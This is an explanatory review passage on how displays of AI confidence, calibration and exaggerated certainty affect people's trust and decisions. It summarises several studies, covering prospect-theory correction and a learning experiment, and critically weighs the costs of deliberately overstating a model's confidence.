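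Experiments also show that cues about uncertainty affect people in ways that don't always help them. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), about 200 participants were more confident in their own decisions when the AI's certainty was high, by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale (partial eta squared 0.12). Whether the AI's advice was correct had a smaller effect (0.03), and adding an explanation had no significant effect.

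*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared ways of displaying a language model's uncertainty. Marking uncertainty token by token made people agree with the AI more often without helping them detect its errors. Showing the uncertainty of the whole answer made people less confident in their own final answers. When the display showed the uncertainty of relations within the answer, people clicked fewer links and searched the web less, although they didn't agree with the AI more often. Displaying uncertainty can therefore discourage people from checking an answer.

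The results of *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) differ from those of Zhang and colleagues. In its question-answering task, the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to its answer, while explanations that cited specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12%. This may be because people can check such evidence against the question, whereas the bars in the income experiment gave them nothing to check. However, *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes earlier research in which citations increased trust even when they only weakly supported an answer.

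### Does calibration change what people do?

Making a model's confidence more accurate may not change how people act. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, showed people a neural network's forecasts in two experiments. In one, 150 people saw a probability of rain and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In the other, 175 people played loan officers. They rated how likely they were to approve a loan, and could change the rating after seeing the probability that the borrower would repay. Each person judged 20 cases and learned the outcome after each one.

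Calibrating the network with isotonic regression lowered its expected calibration error from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain and from 0.064 to 0.006 for loans. The calibration had no significant effect on people's trust, and their actions followed the forecasts about as closely with calibration as without it. The original errors were fairly small, though, and people would have struggled to notice them in 20 cases. The result might have been different with a badly miscalibrated network.

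The researchers also tried to correct for the way people respond to probabilities. Prospect theory, developed by the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky, holds that people treat a probability $p$ as if it were

$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\bigl(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\bigr)^{1/\gamma}}$$

With the study's value of $\gamma = 0.71$, people treat 90% as about 79% and 10% as about 17%. Nizri and colleagues therefore applied an approximate inverse of this function to the calibrated probabilities before displaying them, which raises 80% to above 90%. People's actions then correlated more strongly with the forecasts in both experiments, but their reported trust again stayed the same.

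A stronger correlation doesn't show that people made better decisions. Some of the increase could arise because the correction spreads the displayed numbers further apart, which makes the same pattern of behaviour easier to detect. The correction also deliberately miscalibrates a calibrated forecast, so anyone who takes the displayed number literally will have the wrong probability.

### Why not exaggerate?

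According to Nizri and colleagues, a 2022 study by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou found that presenting an AI as more confident than it should be can make people's final decisions more accurate. This can happen when people give too little weight to good advice. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered 37.0% of questions correctly on their own and 49.8% after seeing an AI's answers, although the researchers had told them the AI was right about 76% of the time. If it was that accurate on these questions, anything that made participants follow it more often would probably have improved their results.

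Exaggerating a model's confidence helps only when people rely on the AI too little. Participants in the study by Steyvers and colleagues already overestimated the models and usually adopted their answers, so exaggeration would have made their judgement of the models worse.

Exaggerated confidence can also push a prediction across a decision threshold. Suppose a doctor investigates any risk of cancer above 1%. If a system reports that a patient is 99.5% likely to be free of cancer when the calibrated figure is 97%, the doctor would send her home without investigating a 3% risk.

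People may also learn to recognize exaggerated confidence. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) asked 200 people to make 50 judgements each about whether a simulated AI was right, using only its stated confidence. They learned the correct answer after each judgement. The AI's confidence followed one of four patterns, but it was right half of the time in all of them.

| AI's confidence | Correct judgements, first 10 trials | Correct judgements, last 10 trials |
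|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed, with higher confidence in wrong answers | 42% | 69% |

The researchers modelled how a participant converts the AI's stated confidence $c$ into a perceived chance $v$ that it is right:

$$\log\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

This has the same form as Platt scaling, except that the person adjusts $b$ and $w$ after each outcome. On average, participants began by assuming that the AI was right about 65% of the time when it reported 50%. Those who saw inflated confidence learned to discount it, and after 50 trials they did as well as those who saw standard confidence. Exaggerating confidence to increase reliance might therefore stop working once people have enough experience with it.

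Participants found reversed confidence much harder to correct for. In the group shown it, 44% failed to reach 60% accuracy in the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. People seem able to adjust for confidence that is uniformly too high or too low, but many seem to fail to learn that higher confidence can mean an answer is less likely to be right.

Learning was also unusually easy in this experiment. An ideal observer who saw only the AI's confidence could have judged correctly 97% of the time whether the AI was right, and each participant learned the outcome immediately. A doctor may wait months to find out whether a diagnosis was right, and may never find out about a patient she sent home.
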